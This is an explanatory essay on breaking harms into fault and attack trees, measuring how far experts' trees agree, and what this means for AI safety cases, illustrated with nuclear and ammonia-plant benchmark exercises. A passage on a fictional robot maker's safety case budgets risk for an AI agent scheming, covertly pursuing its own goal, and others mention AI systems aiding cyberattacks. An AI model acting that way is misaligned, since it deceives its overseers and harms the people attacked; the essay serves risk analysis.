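# How far experts agree when they break AI harms into pathways, and what this means for safety cases

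## Harm pathways, trees and safety cases

Pathway decomposition breaks a harm into the steps and alternative routes that could lead to it. Analysts usually draw the result as a tree, with the harm at the top and its possible causes branching below. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) dates the method to 1961, when engineers used it to look for faults in a missile launch control system. Risk analysts now apply it to power plants, aircraft and data centres. Computer security specialists have their own version, and AI researchers have begun to use both for harms such as AI-assisted cyberattacks.

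Most severe accidents and attacks are too rare for experts to estimate their frequency by counting past cases, but some of the steps that lead to them are common enough to study. An expert can split a harm into steps, estimate each one separately, and combine the estimates by fixed rules. The result depends on how the expert splits the harm, and two competent people can split the same harm differently.

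### How an expert builds a tree

The expert first chooses the top event, which is the harm or failure that the tree is meant to explain. In a fault tree this might be damage to a reactor core, and the expert works back from it to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. The basic events are at the bottom of the tree, and the expert does not split them further.

An attack tree is a fault tree whose top event is an attacker's goal. In the standard example, from *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), the goal is to open a safe. The attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be installed improperly. Any one of these is enough, so an OR gate joins them. To learn the combination, the attacker can find it written down or get it from the owner, for example by eavesdropping. Eavesdropping requires the attacker to listen in on a conversation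 and to get the owner to say the combination aloud, so these two steps meet at an AND gate, which requires all its inputs.

*Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2014) gives a procedure for drawing attack trees that leaves a good deal to the analyst's judgment. The root can be an attacker's goal, a component of the system or an undesirable state. Shostack calls the choice a matter of preference, though he recommends a goal or a high-impact action. He offers several starting lists for the first level of branches, such as people, process and technology, or the stages of a product's life from design to disposal. Analysts who start from different lists may well end up with different attacks. The analyst then asks of every node whether it could happen in another way, and marks the branches that existing protections already block. Schneier checks for completeness by having someone else add whatever is missing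 from the tree, and repeats this over several months if necessary.

Once the branches are in place, the expert assigns values to them. Schneier uses costs as well as probabilities. An OR gate takes the cost of its cheapest input, and an AND gate takes the sum of its inputs' costs. In his example, the cheapest attack on a safe that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the safe's owner pays that person more, so that the bribe would have to be $80,000, the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because the attacker would switch to threats. An analyst who had left threats out of the tree would have overestimated the countermeasure's effect by $20,000, even with the correct price for a bribe.

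An event tree instead runs forward from a starting event, through branches, to its possible outcomes. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) sketch one that starts with the release of an AI model able to write convincing phishing schemes. The branches depend on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method and, if they do not, whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. Analysts of complex systems often combine the two forms, using an event tree for the sequence of events and a fault tree for each safeguard that might fail.

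### Minimal cut sets and probabilities

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is just enough to cause the top event. In *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a computer with two processors, either of which can do the work alone, and three memory units, of which it needs two. While the computer is in use, the failure of any two memory units brings it down. The failure of all three does too, but that set is not minimal because two failures would be enough. Both processors draw on the same power supply, so losing it also stops the computer, despite the spare processor.

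To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst starts at the top event and replaces each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate stay together in one row of a table, and those of an OR gate go into separate rows. When only basic events remain, the analyst deletes every row that contains all the events of a smaller row. Two trees that look different can have the same minimal cut sets, in which case they represent the same ways the harm can happen.

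Probabilities follow the gates. If the inputs are independent of one another and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula calculates the probability that none of the inputs occurs and subtracts it from 1. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, an AND gate combines three events with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, which gives 0.012. An OR gate then combines that result with a further event of probability 0.1, which gives 1 − 0.988 × 0.9, or 0.1108. When probabilities are small, analysts often add up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets instead. This overstates the risk when probabilities are large. For example, ten independent cut sets of probability 0.1 each give a true total of 0.65, but simple addition gives 1.

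Both formulas fail when events depend on one another. The general rule for an AND gate is P(A) × P(B given A), the chance of the first event times the chance of the second once the first has happened. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the extreme case of an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, with probability 0.1. The correct result is 0.1, but an analyst who treats the inputs as independent gets 0.01. A milder form of the problem is common cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once, such as a manufacturing defect shared by a component and its spare. The analyst can add the shared cause to the tree as a basic event, but software cannot find it by analysing the tree before then, because the tree doesn't contain it. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that the search for such causes is quite informal and relies on expert insight. Experts are therefore likely to disagree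 about them.

A made-up chain for an AI-assisted attack within one year, tree A, shows the arithmetic at its simplest. Someone attempts the attack with probability 0.5. An AI system supplies help that the attacker was missing with probability 0.2. The defences fail with probability 0.1. All three must happen, so they form a single minimal cut set, and the probability of a successful attack is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01

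or one in a hundred. Drawn as an event tree, the same chain has four outcomes: no attempt (0.5), an attempt without the AI's help (0.4), an attempt with help that the defences stop (0.09), and a successful attack (0.01).

The multiplication is sound if each number is conditional on the steps before it, so that 0.1 is the chance that the defences fail against an attacker who already has the AI's help. If the expert took the 0.1 from a record of attacks made without AI, the calculation rests on the unstated assumption that the AI's help does not change this chance.

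### What a safety case takes from the tree

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. It has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

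The main parts of a safety case are claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement such as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk". Evidence can be a test result, an expert's opinion or a development log. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines an argument as the rule that links what the developer knows or assumes to the claim. Many cases also list defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), reviewers must assess whether the sub-claims imply that the case has met its objective, and whether the evidence supports them. An incomplete decomposition into pathways undermines the inference from the sub-claims, because the harm may still occur through a pathway that none of them covers, even if they are all true.

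In the cyber risk template from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), the breakdown of harm into risk models determines which tests count as evidence. The template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, and lists risk models for the conventional ones, each made up of a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. In one of these, an AI system enables a person without technical training to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer turns this into proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver hunts for planted weaknesses, and compares the AI system's performance with the apprentice's. These results would be of little use to an expert who thought that fraud by fake voice calls was the main danger.

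In their template, Goemans and colleagues treat the completeness of the list of dangers as a separate claim that needs its own support, and they expect developers to rely on outside assessors for it, including government bodies. They also save work by testing only the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities, because a system that cannot manage these is unlikely to manage anything harder. This is sensible, but it assumes that experts can agree on which routes are easiest for an AI system, and these may not be the ones that are easiest for people. For novel attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release instead of listing routes in advance.

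A developer can also divide a numerical limit among the branches. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) draft a case for a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its product code. The top claim is that the agent's chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Half of this allowance goes to harms that involve human malice. The other half, for harms without malice, is split equally between mistakes and scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues a goal of its own, so each gets 1 in 40,000. The sums work only if every harmful scenario belongs to exactly one branch, so a scenario with several causes goes to the branch of the dominant one. Barrett and colleagues list as defeaters that nobody has yet tried this rule on mixed scenarios and that nobody has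 derived the figure of 1 in 10,000.

Touzet and colleagues warn against treating a safety case as a map of pathways. Its writer looks for the minimum evidence needed for a credible argument, and often replaces a claim that tests cannot settle with one that they can, so a persuasive case may leave plausible failures unexamined. They want developers to model the risks separately and use the results in the case. Feakins and colleagues, who come from traditional safety engineering, have a higher opinion of safety cases when engineers build them properly, but they too put identifying hazards first and base everything else on it. Neither group would accept a safety argument made without first identifying what could go wrong, even if a formal theory of confidence supported it.

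### Three places where experts can differ

Experts may disagree about the definition of the harm, the structure of the tree, or the numbers in it.

Definitions of harm in AI safety vary widely. Feakins and colleagues cite an influential framework by Clymer and colleagues that sets the threshold for catastrophe at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The fictional robot maker's threshold is a loss of more than $10 million, a single death or more than one casualty. Feakins and colleagues ask who should decide these definitions, and at present no regulator or standard does so for frontier AI. The choice can change an estimate greatly, even when experts agree on every fact. An expert who takes the top event of tree A to be any successful attack might report a probability of 0.01. Another who counts only attacks that kill at least a thousand people, perhaps one success in ten,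 would then report 0.001.

Structural disagreement is disagreement about which routes, steps or dependences belong in the tree. Suppose an expert adds to tree A a second, independent route, through a stolen copy of the AI model, with a total probability of 0.02. The OR formula then gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.03, three times the original figure. Adding a route can only raise the total, while adding a step that the attacker must also complete can only lower it. The grouping of events also matters. Touzet and colleagues give an illustrative fault tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. In outline, it is: convincing fakes AND failed oversight OR micro-targeting OR amplification by the platform. On one reading, micro-targeting alone is enough to cause the harm. On another, the campaign always needs the fakes, together with any one of the other three. If the events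 are independent and each has a made-up probability of 0.1, the first reading gives about 0.20 and the second about 0.03.

Parameter disagreement is the simplest of the three. Two experts accept tree A as drawn, but one puts the chance that the AI helps at 0.2 and the other at 0.4, so their totals are 0.01 and 0.02.

Nuclear risk analysts use related terms for the uncertainty in a single analysis. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, revised 2017) covers probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which computes accident frequencies from event and fault trees. It distinguishes parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the input values, and it closely matches parameter disagreement. Model uncertainty arises where analysts could represent some aspect of the plant in several ways,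 none clearly more correct than the others. Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether the analysis leaves out contributors to the risk. Structural disagreement can be a sign of either model or completeness uncertainty, because experts may have considered the same route and modelled it differently, or one of them may never have thought of it.

Disagreement about how to define the harm has no obvious counterpart in this scheme. Reactor analysts compare their results with guidelines for agreed measures, such as the frequency of core damage, so the top event is largely fixed before they start.

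The boundaries are not sharp. The NRC acknowledges that a change in a parameter can amount to a subtle change in the form of the model. In Tree A, for example, an expert who believes that the AI's help also makes the defences easier to beat can either draw that dependence into the tree or leave the diagram unchanged and raise the probability that the defences fail from 0.1 to 0.3. The total is 0.03 either way. If the expert changes only the number, a reader who compares only the diagrams would miss the dependence and record a structural disagreement as a parameter disagreement.

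Completeness uncertainty is the hardest to reduce. When analysts know they have left something out, the NRC lets them extend the model or use a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the omission cannot matter much. For omissions that nobody has recognised, it relies on other protections, such as safety margins. Comparing several experts' trees can reveal some of these omissions, because one expert may include a route that another forgot, but it cannot reveal a route that they all missed.

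## How to measure agreement between two trees

Two experts can draw very different diagrams and still agree about how a harm happens. Andrews and Lunt, in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, give an example with four component failures, here called W, X, Y and Z. In one drawing, an OR gate joins two AND gates, one for W, X and Y and the other for X and Z. In another, an AND gate joins three inputs: X; at least one of W, X and Y; and either Z or both W and Y. The second input adds nothing, because X must fail anyway. Both drawings have the same two minimal cut sets, {X, Z} and {W, X, Y}.

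Equivalent trees can also differ in size. In *Automatic inference of fault tree models via multi-objective evolutionary algorithms*, Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and colleagues (2022) generated failure data from a published propulsion-system fault tree with 23 events and gates. From the data alone, their algorithm found a tree of 14 events and gates with the same minimal cut sets. According to *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015), every attack tree of the kind it studies has infinitely many equivalents, though fixed rewriting rules can bring them all to one standard form. Counting the boxes and gates that two drawings share would mostly measure the experts' drawing habits, so it is better to compare minimal cut sets.

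Someone must first decide which basic events in the two trees are the same. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports that software inspectors could locate the same defect in different places and describe it differently, so two people merged the inspectors' lists before anyone counted the defects. Experts drawing trees may also divide events at different levels of detail. If one expert splits "the AI helps" into gaining access to the model and getting a usable answer, that expert's cut set has an extra event and doesn't match the other's, although both describe the same route.

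Cut sets also leave out the order of events and the events in the middle of the tree. In an example from Gadyatskaya, Mauw and colleagues (2023), in *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling*, an attacker must obtain a credential before using it to log in to a server, and a plain cut set lists the two steps without their sequence. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) point out in *Actual causality in fault trees* that equivalent trees can differ as causal models, because a middle event may be a real thing that someone can intervene on. Their example is a canal lock in Utrecht that opens for migrating fish. It stays shut if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the operator fail to raise the alert. An expert who draws "alert fails" as a separate event can ask what a backup alert would achieve, a question that a list of the two cut sets does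 not prompt.

### Overlap and ratio

The simplest measure of structural agreement divides the number of cut sets that two trees share by the number of different cut sets in the two together:

Overlap = shared cut sets ÷ total distinct cut sets

The measure runs from 0 to 1. Tree A is the three-step chain with a total probability of 0.01. Comparing it with two made-up alternatives shows what the measure can and cannot detect.

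Tree B keeps the attempt at 0.5 and the original route, which succeeds after an attempt with probability 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. It adds a second, independent route that succeeds after an attempt with probability 0.08. The total is

0.5 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.92) ≈ 0.049

Tree C has exactly the steps of tree A, but its author thinks that the same AI help also weakens the defences. Against an attacker who has that help, they fail with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, so the total is

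0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05

The usual way to compare the totals is to divide the highest by the lowest:

Ratio = highest estimate ÷ lowest estimate

| Trees | Shared cut sets | Overlap | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| A and C | 1 of 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B and C | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 1.02 |

Trees A and C have perfect overlap, yet their totals differ fivefold. The experts who drew A and C disagree about how one event changes the chance of another, which cut sets do not record. The University of Nottingham's Resilience Engineering Research Group has published an extension of fault trees that allows for dependent basic events. A simpler remedy is to list each dependence that an expert asserts and count it alongside the cut sets. Tree A then has one item and tree C has two, so their overlap falls to 0.5.

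The ratio fails on trees B and C because their totals are almost the same but they lead to different advice. If a developer removed all of the AI's help from the first route, the risk would fall to zero in tree C but only from 0.049 to 0.04 in tree B. Pooling the two totals would hide this difference.

Both measures have other weaknesses. Overlap gives every cut set the same weight, so A and B would still score 0.5 if the second route had a one-in-a-million chance. It also counts two cut sets that nearly match as simply different. The ratio depends only on the two most extreme experts, so it can rise but never fall as more experts join, and it is undefined if anyone answers zero. The ratio also changes with the wording of the question. Two experts who put the chance that a defence holds at 0.9 and 0.99 differ by a factor of 1.1, but their chances that it fails, 0.1 and 0.01, differ by a factor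 of ten.

Jimenez-Roa and colleagues propose a measure that does give credit for near misses. They write each tree as a table with a row for every cut set and a column for every basic event, and put a 1 wherever the cut set contains the event. If M and N are the tables for two trees, and tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal, the similarity is

RV = tr(MNᵀNMᵀ) ÷ √(tr((MMᵀ)²) × tr((NNᵀ)²))

For trees A and B, this gives 10 ÷ √(9 × 15), or about 0.86. That is well above the plain overlap of 0.5 because the second route in tree B also begins with an attempt. Trees A and C still score a perfect 1.

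Jimenez-Roa and colleagues also found in experiments that a tree could predict the system's failures with little error and still have the wrong cut sets. Two experts may therefore give similar answers about which combinations of failures are dangerous but have different structures in mind.

### Ranks and ratings

Sometimes the order of the pathways matters more than their exact probabilities, for example when a developer has to choose which to test first. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of the same n pathways. If d is the difference between the two ranks of a pathway, and there are no ties, then

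ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

A ρ of 1 means that both experts ranked the pathways in the same order, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. If two experts rank five pathways identically except that they swap the top two, the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, which is high even though they would start testing in different places. ρ also ignores the size of the probabilities, so it can be 1 even when one expert's probabilities are all a hundred times higher than the other's. It covers only the pathways that both experts ranked, so it can't be calculated for trees A and B, which share only one.

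Experts may instead sort pathways into categories, such as "serious" and "not serious". Some of their agreement will then be luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what two people would reach if each used the categories as often as they actually did, but at random. Suppose two experts each call 50 of 100 pathways serious and agree on 90 of the 100. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5, so κ is 0.8. If each instead calls only 10 pathways serious and they again agree on 90, chance agreement rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, and κ falls to 0.44. A low κ can therefore partly reflect how rare one category is. With more than two ordered categories, the basic version also counts a disagreement between "low" and "medium" as heavily as one between "low" and "very high", though weighted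 versions correct this.

For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in the scores that comes from differences between the pathways themselves. One common form is

ICC = V(pathways) ÷ (V(pathways) + V(experts) + V(residual))

where V is a variance. V(experts) captures the tendency of some experts to score everything higher than others do, and V(residual) is whatever remains. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, the result is 0.67. If the experts disagree just as much but score a set of pathways that are more alike, so that the first variance is 1, it drops to 0.33. Values from studies that used different pathways are therefore hard to compare, which matters for experiments on the reliability of security ratings. Some forms leave out V(experts), which raises the first result to 0.8, so a study has to state which form it used.

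Kappa and the intraclass correlation both require every expert to rate the same list of pathways, so they can show very good agreement even when the list leaves out the most dangerous pathway.

### Estimating what both experts missed

The overlap between two experts' lists can suggest how many pathways are on neither. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. A biologist catches and marks some animals, releases them, and later sees how many of a second catch carry a mark. If n₁ is the size of the first catch, n₂ the size of the second and m the number of marked animals in the second, the estimated population is

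N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

For pathways, each expert's list counts as one catch. Suppose one expert lists 12 pathways and another lists 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second expert found half of the first expert's pathways. If the second expert also found half of all pathways, the total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together the experts found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so both missed an estimated 4.

El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the same result in a way that makes the main assumption clear. Six pathways are on both lists, 6 are on the first only, and 4 are on the second only. If one expert finding a pathway doesn't change the chance that the other finds it, the number that both missed is 6 × 4 ÷ 6, again 4.

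Experts with the same training violate this assumption. They tend to notice the pathways they studied and overlook the rest, so their lists overlap more than independent lists of the same length would. Suppose there are 40 pathways, and both experts studied the same 20 in training. Each expert finds half of the familiar ones and a tenth of the others, 12 in all. On average they will share about 5, and the formula will give a total of about 28 instead of 40. If both experts produce the same list of 12, the formula gives 12, which implies that nothing is missing, however many pathways there are.

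The estimate can also be too high. Briand and colleagues note that inspectors who collaborate will find more defects in common, while those who specialise in different types of defect will find fewer. If a specialist in insider threats and a specialist in malware listed 12 and 10 pathways and shared only one, the estimate would be 120. The estimate also rises if whoever compares the lists misses shared pathways because the experts worded them differently. Missing two of the six shared pathways would raise it from 20 to 30.

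### How the method has performed in software inspection

Software inspection is well suited to testing capture-recapture because researchers can use documents whose defects they already know. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) reports that the method was introduced to software inspection in 1992. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found that the method underestimates the remaining faults because inspections do not fully meet its assumptions.

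*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several versions of the method on data from professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Six to eight of them had inspected each of eight requirements documents, which contained 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers applied each version to every possible group of two or more inspectors. The median estimates were consistently too low, and no version was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the versions that allow some defects to be harder to find than others did best, with a median error between 5% and 16%. By that standard, an estimate from two experts' lists of pathways is very rough.

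A rough estimate may still be good enough for a yes-or-no decision. El Emam and Laitenberger simulated two people inspecting code with 30 defects, 1,000 times in each of 48 conditions, and asked whether the estimates led to the right decision about inspecting the code again. Chapman's version, which allows for inspectors of different ability, performed best and did better than the usual practice of never reinspecting. In their example, a team finds 20 of the 30 defects when its organisation requires it to find 57%. An estimate of 24 defects is 20% too low but still leads to the correct decision to stop. For a list of pathways, the equivalent decision is whether to bring in another expert.

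Results outside these controlled conditions are less consistent. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* (2008) used real requirements documents from a student project, with defects that nobody had planted. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. *Robust estimations of fault content with capture–recapture and detection profile estimators* reports that published results vary widely.

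It is harder to estimate the total number of harm pathways than the total number of software defects. In the NASA documents the defects were known in advance, so false alarms could not distort the count. An expert's list of pathways may include some that would never work, and these inflate the estimate. If 3 of the first expert's 12 pathways are impossible and the second expert did not list them, the estimate should be 9 × 10 ÷ 6 = 15 instead of 20. Nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI system could cause harm, so researchers cannot check either figure against a known total.

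## Benchmark exercises in which several teams analysed the same plant

Nobody has a complete list of the ways a power station or chemical plant can fail, so benchmark exercises compare risk analysts with one another to see how far they agree. Several teams receive the same documents about a plant, analyse it independently and then compare their results. The organisers may also fix some of the assumptions and ask every team to calculate again, which shows how much of the difference between their results those assumptions caused.

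### The exercises run from Ispra

In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre began a series of these exercises from its site in Ispra, Italy. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) summarises four of them, on systems reliability, common cause failure, human reliability and event sequences.

In an early exercise on systems reliability, Aniello Amendola reported in 1986, the individual teams' error ranges were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates (cited in Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). For example, one team might put a failure probability at 0.0001 and another at 0.003, with each believing it is right to within a factor of three. The first range ends at 0.0003 and the second starts at 0.001, so at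 least one team is wrong about its accuracy. A likely reason is that a team usually works out its range by varying the numbers in its own tree. In the NRC's terms, that covers parameter uncertainty but not the possibility that another team's tree is better.

The second exercise dealt with common cause failures. According to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987), ten teams had to identify, model and quantify the dependent failures in the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. This system supplies cooling water when the main supply fails.

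*Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) describes the human reliability exercise, in which fifteen teams from eleven countries analysed two cases. The teams came from industry, electricity companies, licensing bodies and research institutes. For the first case, a routine test and maintenance procedure, they estimated how likely it was that the test itself would cause a failure, that existing failures would stay hidden, and that a mistake during the test would disturb the running plant. For the second, a disturbance that had already begun, they estimated the chance that the operators would diagnose it correctly and respond properly. The maintenance case leaves more room for structural disagreement, because analysts have to think of the possible mistakes before they can estimate how likely each one is.

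The event sequence exercise used a European pressurised water reactor. According to CORDIS, the Commission's research database, the German reactor safety organisation GRS planned to analyse a complete event sequence diagram with fault trees, which it considered necessary to describe the whole system's dependencies correctly. Britain's Safety and Reliability Directorate planned to reuse techniques from the common cause and human reliability exercises, according to its own CORDIS entry. The stated aim was to agree on procedures, with no expectation of developing new ones.

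The Joint Research Centre, which organised the nuclear exercises, reported in its *1987 Programme Progress Report Industrial Hazards* (1988) that they had given the participants a common language and taught useful lessons even about fault trees, a technique that people had believed to be well established. In another exercise, described in *Benchmark exercise on expert judgment techniques in PSA Level 2*, Cojazzi, Fogli and colleagues brought together regulators, companies and universities to compare techniques for eliciting probabilities from experts for level 2 PRA, the part of a reactor analysis that starts from core damage and follows what happens to the radioactive material.

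The Joint Research Centre then applied the method to the chemical industry, using an ammonia store with a sea terminal. It listed 13 teams from ten countries at the start. One of them, the consultancy Technica, planned to analyse the plant twice with the same computer package, once quickly with the default settings and once in detail, according to CORDIS. Eleven teams took part between 1988 and 1990. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) report in *ASSURANCE* that the teams' final results differed very widely and that the organisers could not analyse the reasons in enough detail. The Commission part-funded a second exercise, the ASSURANCE project, to find those reasons.

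### Seven analyses of one ammonia store

ASSURANCE ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams from six countries analysed another ammonia store, which had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, a ship terminal and a station for trucks. The teams visited the site once and asked the staff further questions. The organisers gave the plant fictional surroundings to hide its identity, and made the population denser than it really was so that differences between the teams would be easier to see.

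Each team chose its own way of looking for hazards. Some worked back from a release of ammonia to the combinations of failures that could cause it, as in a fault tree. Others went through the equipment and asked what each malfunction might lead to, or relied on checklists. Lauridsen and colleagues report that the teams' lists of accidents differed substantially in detail, but that every team found the most important ones. This is encouraging, though ammonia storage is a familiar technology and the site held only one dangerous substance. Lauridsen and colleagues also warn against extending the conclusion to accident prevention, because the techniques vary greatly in how well they identify hazards and preventive measures.

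Six of the seven teams then estimated how often accidents would happen. Two of them looked up generic frequencies for each type of release and built no fault trees or event trees. The other four combined generic data with fault trees, event trees or both. The seventh team counted safety barriers instead.

The organisers had hoped to separate parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. They could not isolate the effect of a model's structure, because that would have required feeding the same inputs into two different models, and the teams' sets of basic events overlapped only in part. They could therefore only describe the structural differences, although they could measure the spread in the numbers. The teams' reports remained unpublished, so outsiders cannot calculate the overlap between their cut sets either.

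The organisers did ask every team to assess the same eleven accidents, such as the rupture of a particular pipe. The table below gives the highest estimated frequency divided by the lowest for each accident. The middle column uses the teams' first estimates, and the right-hand column uses their second, made after they agreed on some facts about the plant. The summary table at the end of the ASSURANCE report mostly repeats the second set, so its ranges differ from those of the first estimates.

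| Accident | First estimates | Second estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Truck unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| 10-inch pipe ruptures | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank ruptures | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 250 | 250 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |
| 20-inch pipe ruptures | 100 | 15 |
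| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 100 | 50 |
| 8-inch feed pipe leaks | 42 | 26 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| Another 4-inch pipe breaks | 12 | 19 |

In the first round, the teams disagreed most about the truck unloading arm. One team expected it to fail about once in 270 years and another about once in 6.7 million years. The median ratio of the highest to the lowest estimate for the eleven accidents was about 150.

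Much of this disagreement came from different assumptions about the plant rather than about how equipment fails. For the 10-inch pipe, the teams assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres. Some assumed it was in use all year, and one assumed 20 hours a year. When all the teams assumed 10 metres of pipe in use for 8,000 hours a year, the ratio fell from 20,000 to 6. Lauridsen and colleagues partly blame their own wording, which left the length of pipe unclear, and partly the teams' limited contact with the plant's staff.

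The ratio for the truck unloading arm hardly changed, because the teams disagreed about how to break the accident into causes. One team used four: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Generic data existed only for a broken arm. The team guessed the other three frequencies, which made up most of its total of about one accident in 480 years. The highest of the other five estimates was one in 170,000 years. Lauridsen and colleagues regard the team's estimate as exceptionally pessimistic, and without it the ratio would be 40.

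It is not obviously wrong, though. If the other teams' generic rates covered only mechanical breakage, those teams left out three ways for ammonia to escape. If the rates came from records of every kind of disconnection, they already included those causes, and the guesses were probably too high. The comparison shows which branches produced the difference, but not which team was closer to the truth.

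Agreeing on facts did not always bring the estimates closer together. The ratio fell for seven accidents, rose for three and stayed the same for one. The largest rise was for the rupture of a truck's tank, where one team's second estimate was more than 600 times its first. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the second set of ranges as mostly one to two orders of magnitude, with the truck unloading arm as the exception. By their figures, the ship unloading arm and the tanks of the ship and the truck are also exceptions.

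### Agreement on the order of the accidents

The teams agreed better on which accidents were the most and least frequent. Four of the six teams that estimated frequencies ranked accidents at the ship unloading arm as the most frequent. Lauridsen and colleagues report full agreement that the rupture of a truck's tank was the least likely accident, but their table of first estimates contains at least one exception. One team estimated 12 ruptures in 100 million years for the truck's tank and only 2 for the 10-inch pipe.

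Teams can agree on the top and bottom of a list and still disagree about much of the middle. Spearman's ρ, calculated from the first estimates for each of the fifteen pairs of teams on the accidents both assessed, ranges from 0.03 to 0.87, with a median of about 0.6. The pair with the lowest value put the 10-inch pipe at opposite ends of their lists, and without that pipe their ρ would be 0.48. The teams agreed more closely on rankings than the raw frequencies suggest, but two of them could easily have given a plant manager different advice about what to fix second or third.

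The team that counted barriers ranked the accidents in almost the opposite order. It ranked them by how many independent failures had to coincide to cause each one, which is the size of the accident's smallest minimal cut set. The truck's tank was among the most likely accidents because one or two failures were enough, and the ship unloading arm was among the least likely because it needed more than three. Lauridsen and colleagues object that the number of barriers means little without a judgment of how strong each one is, since one very reliable barrier can protect better than four weak ones.

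### What counts as a catastrophic rupture

As well as estimating frequencies, the teams calculated how far a dangerous cloud of ammonia would travel. For the refrigerated tank, they analysed different accidents because they interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some assumed that the whole contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the outer concrete wall held the liquid, so that only vapour escaped through the damaged roof. One team assumed that 40% of the roof failed. The teams' estimates of the distance at which the gas would still kill 1% of the people exposed ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres in the same weather.

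The teams disagreed about the physics of a ship's tank rupture. When cold liquid ammonia spills onto water, part of it dissolves and part evaporates, and the teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%. Their estimates of the lethal distance in calm weather ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Better experiments could narrow that range, but they would not help with the refrigerated tank, where the teams first needed to agree on what they were estimating.

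At the end of the project, Lauridsen and colleagues rated the sources of uncertainty from one to five stars. Only the definition of the scenario received five. The failure frequencies of loading arms and pressurised tanks received four, as did the choice of model for how the gas spreads. Differences in the initial search for hazards received two, because all the teams had found the main accidents. The organisers acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgment of one plant, but the ratings suggest that teams can list the same accidents and still define them differently.

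Lauridsen and colleagues also found that the usual three types of uncertainty did not describe the spread very well. They added "operational" uncertainty for the choices analysts make, such as which database to use, where to draw the boundary of the analysis and which national rules to follow. Two teams could even take different failure rates from the same source.

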